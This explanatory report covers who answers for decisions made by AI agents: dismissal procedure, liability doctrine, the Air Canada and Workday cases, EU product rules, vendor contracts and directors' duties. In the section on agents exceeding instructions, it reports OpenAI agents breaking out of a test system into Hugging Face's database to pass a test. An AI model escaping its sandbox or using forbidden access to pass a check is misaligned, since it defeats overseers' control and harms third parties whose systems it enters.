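# Accountability and incident response when an AI system makes an organisation's decisions

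## How organisations support and check a human manager's decisions

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for it and accept the consequences. In most organisations, managers make the decisions, and over many decades employers, insurers and courts have developed arrangements for dealing with managers' mistakes. Some organisations now use AI systems to make the same kinds of decisions, such as whom to interview, which invoice to pay and whether to accept an insurance claim. Incident response is the work that follows when such a decision goes wrong, from the first sign of trouble to an explanation of the cause. How well the older arrangements suit AI systems depends on what they do for an organisation and what they require of the decision-maker.

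### One wrongful dismissal

Suppose a manager at a British retail chain dismisses a stockroom worker for theft. The stock count was wrong, and the missing goods were in another branch. The manager never showed the worker the count and had made up her mind before their meeting.

This example is set in Britain because the steps that should follow are written down there. Acas (2015), the public body that advises British employers and workers, publishes a code of practice that it calls the minimum an employer should follow. Working Families' *The Acas Code* explains that an employer should establish the facts, hear the employee's side before deciding, and allow an appeal. The worker appeals, and a more senior manager opens the written record that Acas advises employers to keep of each case. Morrish Solicitors' *ACAS Code of Practice* says the code requires written notice with the evidence attached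 and, where possible, different people to investigate and decide. The record should show that both were done. In this case, the same person is listed as investigator and decision-maker, and there is no stock count. The senior manager asks that colleague what evidence she had when she decided. With luck, the organisation reinstates the worker with back pay and the matter ends there.

If it doesn't, the worker finds a lawyer. Without a fair process, a dismissal is likely to be unfair however good the reason, according to *Disciplinary, dismissal and grievance procedures*, a factsheet from ACCA, the accountants' professional body. An employment tribunal, the court that hears such claims, must take the code into account. In some types of claim, it can raise or cut the award by up to 25% if one side unreasonably failed to follow the code, as Acas (2026) notes in a consultation on a new version.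 The chain's own lawyer sees how little is in the file and will probably advise a settlement. If the chain has employment practices liability insurance, which covers claims by staff over dismissal and similar wrongs, it notifies the insurer. The insurer may pay the legal costs and the settlement above an agreed amount, and may ask more about the chain's procedures before renewing the policy.

The manager is an employee too, so the organisation can take her through the same disciplinary procedure she skipped. The flow chart in Acas' *Discipline and grievances at work* starts with informal action, followed by a first written warning, a final written warning and dismissal, with a chance to appeal. She gets a first warning and some training. The personnel department then changes its form so that no dismissal letter goes out without the evidence and a second signature.

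All this is slow and expensive. Acas puts the cost of formal disciplinary and grievance procedures to UK employers at £2.36 billion a year. What the money buys is five jobs, which are easy to run together because the same meeting or document often serves several of them:

- compensating the injured person, here with reinstatement, back pay or a settlement;
- identifying who answers, which means the chain before the tribunal and the manager before the chain;
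- reconstructing what happened, from the file and from the people involved;
- correcting the decision-maker;
- teaching the organisation, so that other managers don't repeat the mistake.

Accountability involves several jobs, including compensating the worker and learning from what went wrong, and an organisation can do one well while neglecting the rest. After a quick confidential settlement, the worker is compensated but nobody may learn anything from the incident. A thorough internal inquiry can find the exact cause and still leave the worker without compensation. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether accountability works for AI in general, because the answer can differ for each job.

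### Handing the decision to an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, spending money or changing records. Software acts as an agent if it sends the stockroom worker's dismissal letter and closes the payroll record, but not if it only drafts the letter for the manager to edit. The developer is the company that builds and trains the underlying AI model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system to act on its behalf. In the example, the retail chain would be the deployer, and the developer would usually be a separate company with no knowledge of the worker.

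The dismissal was a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects someone's job, money, health, safety or legal position. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It is narrower than accountability, since the manager had to explain the dismissal to her employer whether or not she owed the worker compensation. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour directly or indirectly caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

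Organisations can involve an AI system in a decision in three ways, and the differences matter a great deal for who can answer afterwards.

When an AI system advises, for example by ranking applicants or flagging a suspicious stock count, an identifiable manager still makes the decision. The organisation can therefore still hear appeals against the manager's decision, interview the manager about it and reprimand them.

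**The AI decides subject to human approval.** The system makes the decision, and a person confirms or rejects it before it takes effect. One example is the 2026 dismissal of a worker at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent. Humans reviewed the agent's recommendation and carried it out, Pandey reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

**The AI decides and acts alone.** Nobody looks at the individual decision until after it has taken effect, if at all. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, has hired this way. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the CVs, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers.

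One company used human approval for dismissing people but not for hiring them. Since the arrangement depends on the decision, an outsider who knows only that an organisation "uses agents" knows little about who decided what.

The boundaries also move in practice. An approver who sees only the system's own summary cannot catch errors in it, and an adviser whose advice everyone follows is in effect making the decisions. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45% of surveyed managers at large companies believed their people use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. A California law signed in 2026, SB 947, seems intended to address this problem. It bars employers in the state from disciplining or dismissing workers based on AI alone. Where an employer relies "primarily" on AI output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with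 other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that summarises press reports. A reviewer who approved a decision based only on the system's own reasoning wouldn't satisfy that rule.

### What the arrangements assume about the decision-maker

The procedures in the retail example depend on five assumptions about the manager. Nobody had to state them, because they are true of almost any human in the job.

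A human manager is a legal person with assets and a career. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law recognises as able to own property, make contracts and appear in court, which includes companies but not AI agents. The shop workers whom Andon Labs' agent hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, as Lichtenberg notes, because an agent can't employ anybody. This difference probably matters less for compensation than for identifying who answers for a decision. A worker wronged by a manager would mostly collect from the employer and its insurer, not from the manager's savings, because the law generally makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of the job (vicarious liability). But when a manager's name is on a letter, the worker, the personnel department and the tribunal know where to start. An agent's output carries no such name unless the deployer supplies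 one, and many haven't. IT Pro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed by the software company Asana in 2025 had no idea whom to contact when a problem with AI arose.

An organisation can question a human manager about her decision. The senior manager who heard the appeal asked her what she had seen and why she was so sure. Her answer might have been false or self-serving, but she remembered the day, other people could contradict her, and a lie would have made things worse for her. An AI agent will also answer when someone asks why it did something, but its answer may not describe what actually produced the decision, and it may have no memory of the event.

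A sanction such as a written warning changes a manager's behaviour because she wants to keep her job, and it changes her colleagues' behaviour because they hear about it. The deployer of an AI agent can rewrite its instructions, remove its permissions or replace the model, and any of these may well fix the fault, much as retraining might for a person. These measures don't deter the agent, because it has no salary or reputation to protect, so any deterrent effect has to fall on the people who chose it, set it up and were supposed to monitor it.

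Slow checks can work for a human manager because she makes relatively few decisions. A store manager might dismiss a handful of people in a year, so an appeal that takes a month can catch a bad habit before it has done much damage. An AI agent with a mistaken rule in its instructions might settle 200 insurance claims an hour around the clock, which adds up to another 24,000 in the five days after the first complaint. A procedure that begins when an injured person complains, and then waits for a meeting, is too slow to limit harm at that rate, even if it reaches the right result in every case.

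Finally, a human manager's errors are largely independent of her colleagues' errors. Insurance is the clearest example of why this matters. If 1,000 managers each have a 1% chance in a given year of making a decision that leads to a serious claim, and their errors are independent, their insurer can expect ten claims a year, with a standard deviation of about three. A year with more than twenty will be very rare. If copies of a single AI model do all 1,000 jobs instead, and there is a 1% chance each year that the model has a fault which produces a serious claim in every job, the expected number of claims is still ten, but each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because copies of a model work from different instructions and see different cases. But an insurer that priced AI managers as if their errors were independent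 could still be badly short of money in a bad year.

Human managers don't fit these assumptions perfectly either. Some ignore warnings, some lie to investigators, and a bad company policy can lead a hundred of them to make the same mistake at once. The arrangements still work because the assumptions hold often enough. The table lists each job, the mechanism that does it for human managers, and the assumption that mechanism depends on most.

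| Job | Mechanism for a human manager | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate the injured | Reinstatement, settlement, insurance | A legal person with assets stands behind the decision; errors are largely independent |
| Identify who answers | Job title, signed letter, employment contract | The decision-maker is a legal person with a place in the organisation |
| Reconstruct what happened | Case file, interviews, appeal hearing | The decision-maker can be questioned |
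| Correct the decision-maker | Warning, training, dismissal | The decision-maker has a career and responds to sanctions |
| Teach the organisation | Changed forms and policies, word of mouth | Errors come slowly enough to learn from before they multiply |

### How far agents decide in late 2026

How much of this matters today depends on how often AI systems act alone, and surveys differ on how often they do. The most recent survey is by the accounting and consulting firm EY with the research company Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Lower-risk internal work was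 far more common, at 83%.

Pogorelec describes a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. More than half said that the AI their teams use can either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. This is weak evidence of more autonomy than EY found, because the question covered chatbots, predictive analytics and older process automation as well as agents, and the managers were reporting what they believed their teams were running. In the same survey, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, which is a reason to be careful with the other answers.

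Other evidence points to more caution. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in a July 2026 survey limited agents to looking things up. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month is probably partly due to who happened to answer, but it doesn't suggest a rush to remove the human reviewer.

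These findings can be reconciled. EY asked whether agents may take material decisions at all, and an organisation that lets an agent approve small refunds could reasonably say yes while keeping people in charge of nearly everything else. The 41% is a share of organisations, not of decisions. Together, the findings suggest that agents commonly act alone in routine work and that a substantial minority of organisations trust them with money or contracts.

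Problems with AI agents are already common enough that organisations need a procedure for handling them. According to EconoTimes, 99% of respondents to the EY survey reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous twelve months that required someone to step in or put something right. EY didn't assess severity, so that figure must include many trivial incidents. Only 6% said they could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

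## Who is liable in law for a decision an AI agent made

When a manager's decision injures someone, the injured person can usually sue the manager's employer on familiar legal grounds. If an AI agent made the same decision, the deployer is still the obvious defendant, but the grounds change, and on some of them the claimant has to prove more.

### How a manager's act becomes the employer's

English and American law have one set of rules for wrongs and another for contracts. The main rule for wrongs is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer wasn't at fault. Suppose a warehouse manager orders pallets to be stacked too high and one falls on a visiting driver. To hold the company liable, the driver must show that the manager was careless, that her carelessness caused the injury, and that she was an employee acting in the course of her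 job. The company can't avoid liability by proving that it hired and trained her well.

"In the course of the job" can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, despite the company's printed instructions not to. The company still had to pay, because he was doing the work it employed him to do, however badly. The UK Supreme Court found a limit in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), where an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. It held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not his employer's business.

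Managers also make contracts, and whether a contract binds the employer depends on the manager's authority. Actual authority is what the employer has allowed. Apparent authority exists when the employer's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the manager has permission. A purchasing manager who may spend up to £50,000 has no actual authority to sign an £80,000 order for forklifts. But if the company gave her the title and let her deal with the supplier for years without mentioning a limit, the order probably binds the company. If the supplier knew about the limit, the order doesn't bind the company unless the company ratifies it, which means approving it afterwards with knowledge of the material facts. A company with that knowledge can ratify the order simply by keeping and using the forklifts.

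Some claims, such as the stockroom worker's for unfair dismissal, don't require any of this. His claim was against the retail chain from the start, because the law puts the duty to dismiss fairly on the employer itself. If an AI agent had sent the letter, the chain would still have dismissed him and would still have to prove its reason, which would probably be harder if no manager had ever formed a view of the case.

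### Software in the manager's place

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong. Software isn't a person and owes nobody a duty, so it can't commit a wrong for which the deployer would be vicariously liable. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf and under their control, so an AI agent doesn't qualify.

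If an AI agent plans the stacking in the warehouse and makes the same mistake, the driver can't rely on the agent's carelessness. He has to show that the company was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. If the company tested it thoroughly and reasonable testing wouldn't have caught the fault, he may lose a case he would have won if a human manager had made the same error. A court could avoid this result by treating the agent's error as if an employee had made it, but that would be a new step.

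Claimants therefore turn to other grounds.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The deployer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would, and so caused the loss | The deployer took reasonable care, or nobody could have foreseen the error; courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused injury or damage | Software may not count as a product; lost wages and similar losses usually don't qualify |
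| Discrimination | A decision or selection practice disadvantaged a protected group | The claimant can't show that the software assessed them, or the employer can justify the practice |
| Contract | The deployer broke a promise to the claimant, who lost money | The claimant had no contract, as with a rejected job applicant, or its terms limit what they can recover |

### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

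The most widely cited ruling on negligence by chatbot concerns Air Canada's bereavement fares. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these reduced fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could travel first and apply within 90 days, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied in time. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but didn't pay the refund.

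Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means that someone with a duty to be careful made a careless statement, and another person reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

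Rivers's reasoning on carelessness matters most for later cases. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used and couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, so Rivers concluded that it hadn't taken reasonable care. If other judges reason this way, the loss of vicarious liability will matter much less, because a deployer that can't explain the error will lose.

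Moffatt v. Air Canada was a small claim, which limits how far it can be relied on. An airline employee argued Air Canada's case, and a lawyer with test results might have done better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to fellow legal scholars written within days of the decision, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024) considered it an incremental milestone that built on earlier law about pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind any court. The chatbot also only gave information, while Moffatt bought the tickets and airline staff handled the refund.

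### Discrimination law and the Workday case

A claimant in a discrimination case may not need to prove carelessness. US law recognises disparate impact, where a hiring practice rejects a protected group, such as people over 40, at a disproportionate rate without enough justification. The doctrine suits claims about software because it does not require intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their inquiries into disparate impact, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports. New York and New Jersey took the opposite approach, and private lawsuits continue.

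The most important of these cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday answered that it only sells software and that the anti-discrimination statutes don't cover it.

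Those statutes define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable on that basis if, as Mobley alleges, its customers had delegated rejecting applicants to it. The legal agent is Workday the company, not its software. To test Workday's argument, the court imagined a vendor that knowingly sells unsuspecting employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack intent, so if the statutes didn't reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The court also found nothing in the statutes or the case law that distinguishes delegating a function to software from delegating it to a human.

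In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group. In June 2026 it refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that claims under California law can now proceed even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. The court also rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable where its customer wasn't, because under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. It threw out a late claim about Asian American applicants and allegations about Workday's own hiring.

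On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes that it says could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Workday also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

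Workday's point about scoring is serious, whatever its merits in this case, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether software, a recruiter or both assessed the application. Someone who can't show that the tool assessed them may have no claim against the company that made it. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, one of the newer suits that Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* describes, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead of statistics. The Act gives people rights over reports that others compile about them for employers.

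None of this removes the employer's liability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Product liability and the new European rules

Claimants can often win a product liability case without proving that anyone was careless. But in most US states they must show physical injury or damage to property other than the product itself, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Someone who missed out on a job, or a supplier whose invoice an agent refused, has lost only money. Product liability therefore matters more for an agent that steers a forklift than for one that runs a payroll.

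The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The software's developer counts as its manufacturer. So does any business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, which could include a deployer that retrains a model for its own use.

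The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. When only the developer can inspect an AI system's workings, these rules may help claimants more than not having to prove fault.

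However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data that people use for work are mostly excluded. If an agent wrongly dismissed a worker, she could recover lost wages only if she could show that they resulted from one of these kinds of harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, which might have helped her, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

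An EU directive takes effect through each member state's legislation, and the deadline for passing it is also 9 December 2026. In September 2025, for example, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to replace the country's 1989 act. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite the law. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. Developers update AI systems constantly, so lawyers will probably argue about when each version reached the market.

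### Contracts that an agent makes

Contract law provided for software earlier than other areas of law did. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human on either side knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A company therefore can't cancel an order merely because no person approved it.

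The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act was written with fixed-rule ordering systems in mind and barely addresses a program that misunderstands its own user. It lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. An error by a company's own agent mostly falls under the ordinary law of mistake, under which a contract usually stands unless the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

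It is hard to establish who knew what when both sides of a trade are programs. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to do so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader sued for breach of contract and won. To decide whether the trader had known of the mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew and expected when he wrote the program. This approach works much less well for an AI agent that chooses its own way of doing a task than for a program that simply carries out what its programmer wrote, because the agent's developer may never have thought about ether and the deployer may have typed a single sentence.

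Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives a more everyday example in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. The hotel did nothing wrong and couldn't have known what the user expected to spend. The firm discusses the example alongside S. 5051, a Senate bill under which a federal standards agency would identify ways to delegate limited, checkable permissions to agents. With such permissions, the hotel could at least see what the agent was allowed to spend. It is still unsettled who pays when an agent exceeds its permissions.

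### "The agent exceeded its instructions"

A deployer facing an unexpected bill or a legal claim will want to argue that it had forbidden the agent's action. How far this argument helps depends on the claim.

In contract law, an internal limit on what an AI agent may do probably gives the company very little protection. Suppose a company instructs its purchasing agent never to spend more than £50,000 but connects it to an account with no limit, and the agent orders £80,000 of forklifts. The supplier saw an order from the company's own system. A judge could compare this with apparent authority or treat the system as the company's tool, and would probably hold the company to the order either way. The exception is an order so strange that the supplier must have realised it was an error. Even then, the company has to act quickly, because if it learns of the order and lets delivery go ahead, it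 may well have ratified the order.

When an AI agent commits a wrong, the old employment cases offer an analogy, although vicarious liability doesn't strictly apply. Pringle (2026) recounts in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that, in 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke out of their test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass. This makes them look more like the bus driver, who used forbidden means to do his job, than the auditor, who acted on a grudge. If judges follow that comparison, organisations will seldom escape liability by arguing that an agent disobeyed them, because an agent that goes wrong is usually doing its assigned job badly.

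In a negligence claim, a written instruction limiting what the agent may do is evidence that can help or hurt the deployer. It shows that the company thought about the risk, but if the company then gave the agent the technical ability to ignore the limit, the claimant will ask why. On 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Stephen Weiss, a department official, pointed to limits on agents' authority, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Claimants' lawyers will surely quote the guidance, although it doesn't set a standard for civil lawsuits.

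Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The rule was enacted by AB 316 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It may have been largely unnecessary. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, and gave Air Canada's as an example of an attempt.

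Business groups agreed with the aim but feared that judges might exclude all evidence about how a system behaved, so the final text lets defendants bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It does seem narrow. A deployer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, and with new technology that will sometimes be true. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue, so the driver in the warehouse would still have to prove that the company was careless.

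### How vendors and deployers divide the loss

The injured person sues whoever the law allows. The defendant may then try to recover any damages from someone else, and the contract between vendor and deployer usually determines whether they can.

AI vendors' standard business terms commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Many vendors agree to indemnify customers (cover their losses) if someone sues over copyright, but they are much less willing to do so for a bad decision. Suppose a company pays £60,000 a year for an agent that handles invoices, and the agent pays £2 million to fraudsters. Even if the vendor was plainly at fault, the cap leaves the company with £1.94 million of the loss. Vendors often build their products on another developer's model,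 under a contract that also caps that developer's liability.

A large customer can negotiate its contract with the AI vendor. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to review warranties, indemnities and rights to audit the vendor's system. A small customer usually has to accept the vendor's terms or go without the system, although British courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in standard terms, even between businesses.

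Such terms don't bind the rejected applicant or the injured driver, who never agreed to them. The ruling that Workday may be directly liable is therefore important for vendors, because a liability cap in a customer contract doesn't protect them from applicants' claims. Vendors may respond by asking customers for an indemnity. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would void such indemnities for developers of the most advanced models.

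### What precedent is worth

In the stockroom case, the chain's lawyer could read a thin file and advise a settlement the same day because thousands of earlier cases and the Acas code had established what a reasonable employer does before dismissing someone, and roughly what a dismissal like this one costs.

The standard of care for AI agents is still unclear. If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of insurance claims where human staff wrongly refused 4%, the insurer can argue that it wasn't careless because it halved the error rate. A customer whose claim was wrongly refused can still argue that any clerk would have seen the mistake, since software often fails on cases people find easy. Courts could reasonably compare the agent with a human or with the best agent on the market, or could ask only whether the insurer tested it properly. Each test gives a different answer, so a company that wants to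 do the right thing can't tell how much testing is enough.

A claimant who expects to win damages D with probability p, and to spend c on the case, should accept any settlement offer above pD − c. A defendant who puts the claimant's chances at q, and expects to spend k, should pay anything up to qD + k. They can settle only if the first figure is no higher than the second. This means that the difference between their estimates of the claimant's chances, multiplied by the damages at stake, (p − q)D, must not exceed their combined costs, c + k.

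Suppose a dismissal claim is worth £40,000 and each side would spend £8,000 on going to court. If a human manager made the decision, the worker's lawyer might put the worker's chance of winning at 60% and the employer's lawyer might put it at 50%. The worker should accept anything above £16,000 and the employer should pay up to £28,000, so they can settle between those figures. If an AI agent made the decision and there is no precedent, the worker's lawyer might say 80% and the employer's lawyer 30%. The worker wants at least £24,000 and the employer will pay no more than £20,000, so they go to court.

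People also settle out of fear or fatigue, so this model of settlement overstates how many cases will reach a judge. But it explains why large claims are the hardest to settle early, because the parties' disagreement grows with the sum at stake while legal costs usually grow more slowly. Insurers need the same odds and values to set premiums. More court decisions would make these easier to estimate, but someone has to pay for each case. A company that fears a bad precedent can also settle generously and confidentially, which compensates the claimant without reducing the uncertainty for later claimants.

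### Whether existing law is enough

Liability for AI agents' decisions became a national political argument in the United States in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will do more than new rules to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Pringle reports that in September Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

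There is a decent case for relying on existing liability law. Courts routinely apply old principles to new facts, and Rivers needed no AI statute to hold Air Canada liable. The court in *Mobley* told Workday there was no need to wait for a legislative fix, because Congress had already written "agent" into the definition of an employer. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong, and a company that causes no harm pays no damages.

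Some legal experts doubt that the cybersecurity and product liability law the administration is relying on is strong enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), which also found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something for which a human could be prosecuted and leave nobody liable. The administration may also be softening its position. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the site of the software vendor Emergent, reports that the task force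 has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps, and they disagree about who should be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it didn't reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill, would make developers liable for defects and deployers liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A deployer could also ask the court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability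 Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The argument for holding developers liable is that one developer can fix a fault in every copy of a model, while each deployer sees only its own copy. The argument against is that the deployer chose the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision, and will be less careful if someone else pays for the damage. Each argument is right in some cases. The developer should be liable when a model breaks into other companies' systems during a test, while the deployer should be mostly liable when it lets an agent spend without limit from a bank account.

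For ordinary business decisions, the critics' case is weaker than it is for hacking. An employer is liable for an unfair or discriminatory dismissal, and a buyer for its orders, whether or not a human was involved. The remaining gap is for claimants like the warehouse driver, who have no contract or statute to rely on when a careful deployer's agent makes a careless mistake. Trahan's draft might give him a claim against the developer. He would be in the same position as after a human manager's mistake only if the law made the deployer liable for the agent's error without proof of fault.

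## The person named as responsible for the agent

When an AI agent injures someone, the organisation is usually liable for compensation. But people inside it have to explain the organisation's actions at a hearing and change how it works, so most organisations name someone to answer for the agent: a director, a senior manager, an in-house "owner", or an approver who confirms the agent's decisions one by one. Naming someone is much easier than putting that person in a position to prevent harm, or even to explain it afterwards.

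### Directors

Under the Companies Act 2006, British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. The leading case on delegated work is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Barings, a bank, collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million on unauthorised trades in Singapore, while his superiors believed he was making large profits at almost no risk. The High Court disqualified three of them from acting as company directors. It held that directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it, and must know enough about the business to do so. A director who can't explain why an AI purchasing agent's savings look so good is in much the same position as Leeson's superiors.

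Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is more lenient. Since *Caremark* (1996), its courts have held directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring what it showed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that lets agents settle insurance claims runs a similar risk if it never asks for a report on the agents, but it is probably safe if it receives even a mediocre report every quarter.

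Directors owe these duties to the company, so the stockroom worker or a rejected applicant can't sue them for a breach. In practice, lawsuits over such breaches follow very large losses. They give boards a reason to ask about agents but do little about a single bad decision.

### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulators make an individual responsible for each part of a business. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority approves a firm's senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach in their own area, or who breaks the conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to keep that area under effective control.

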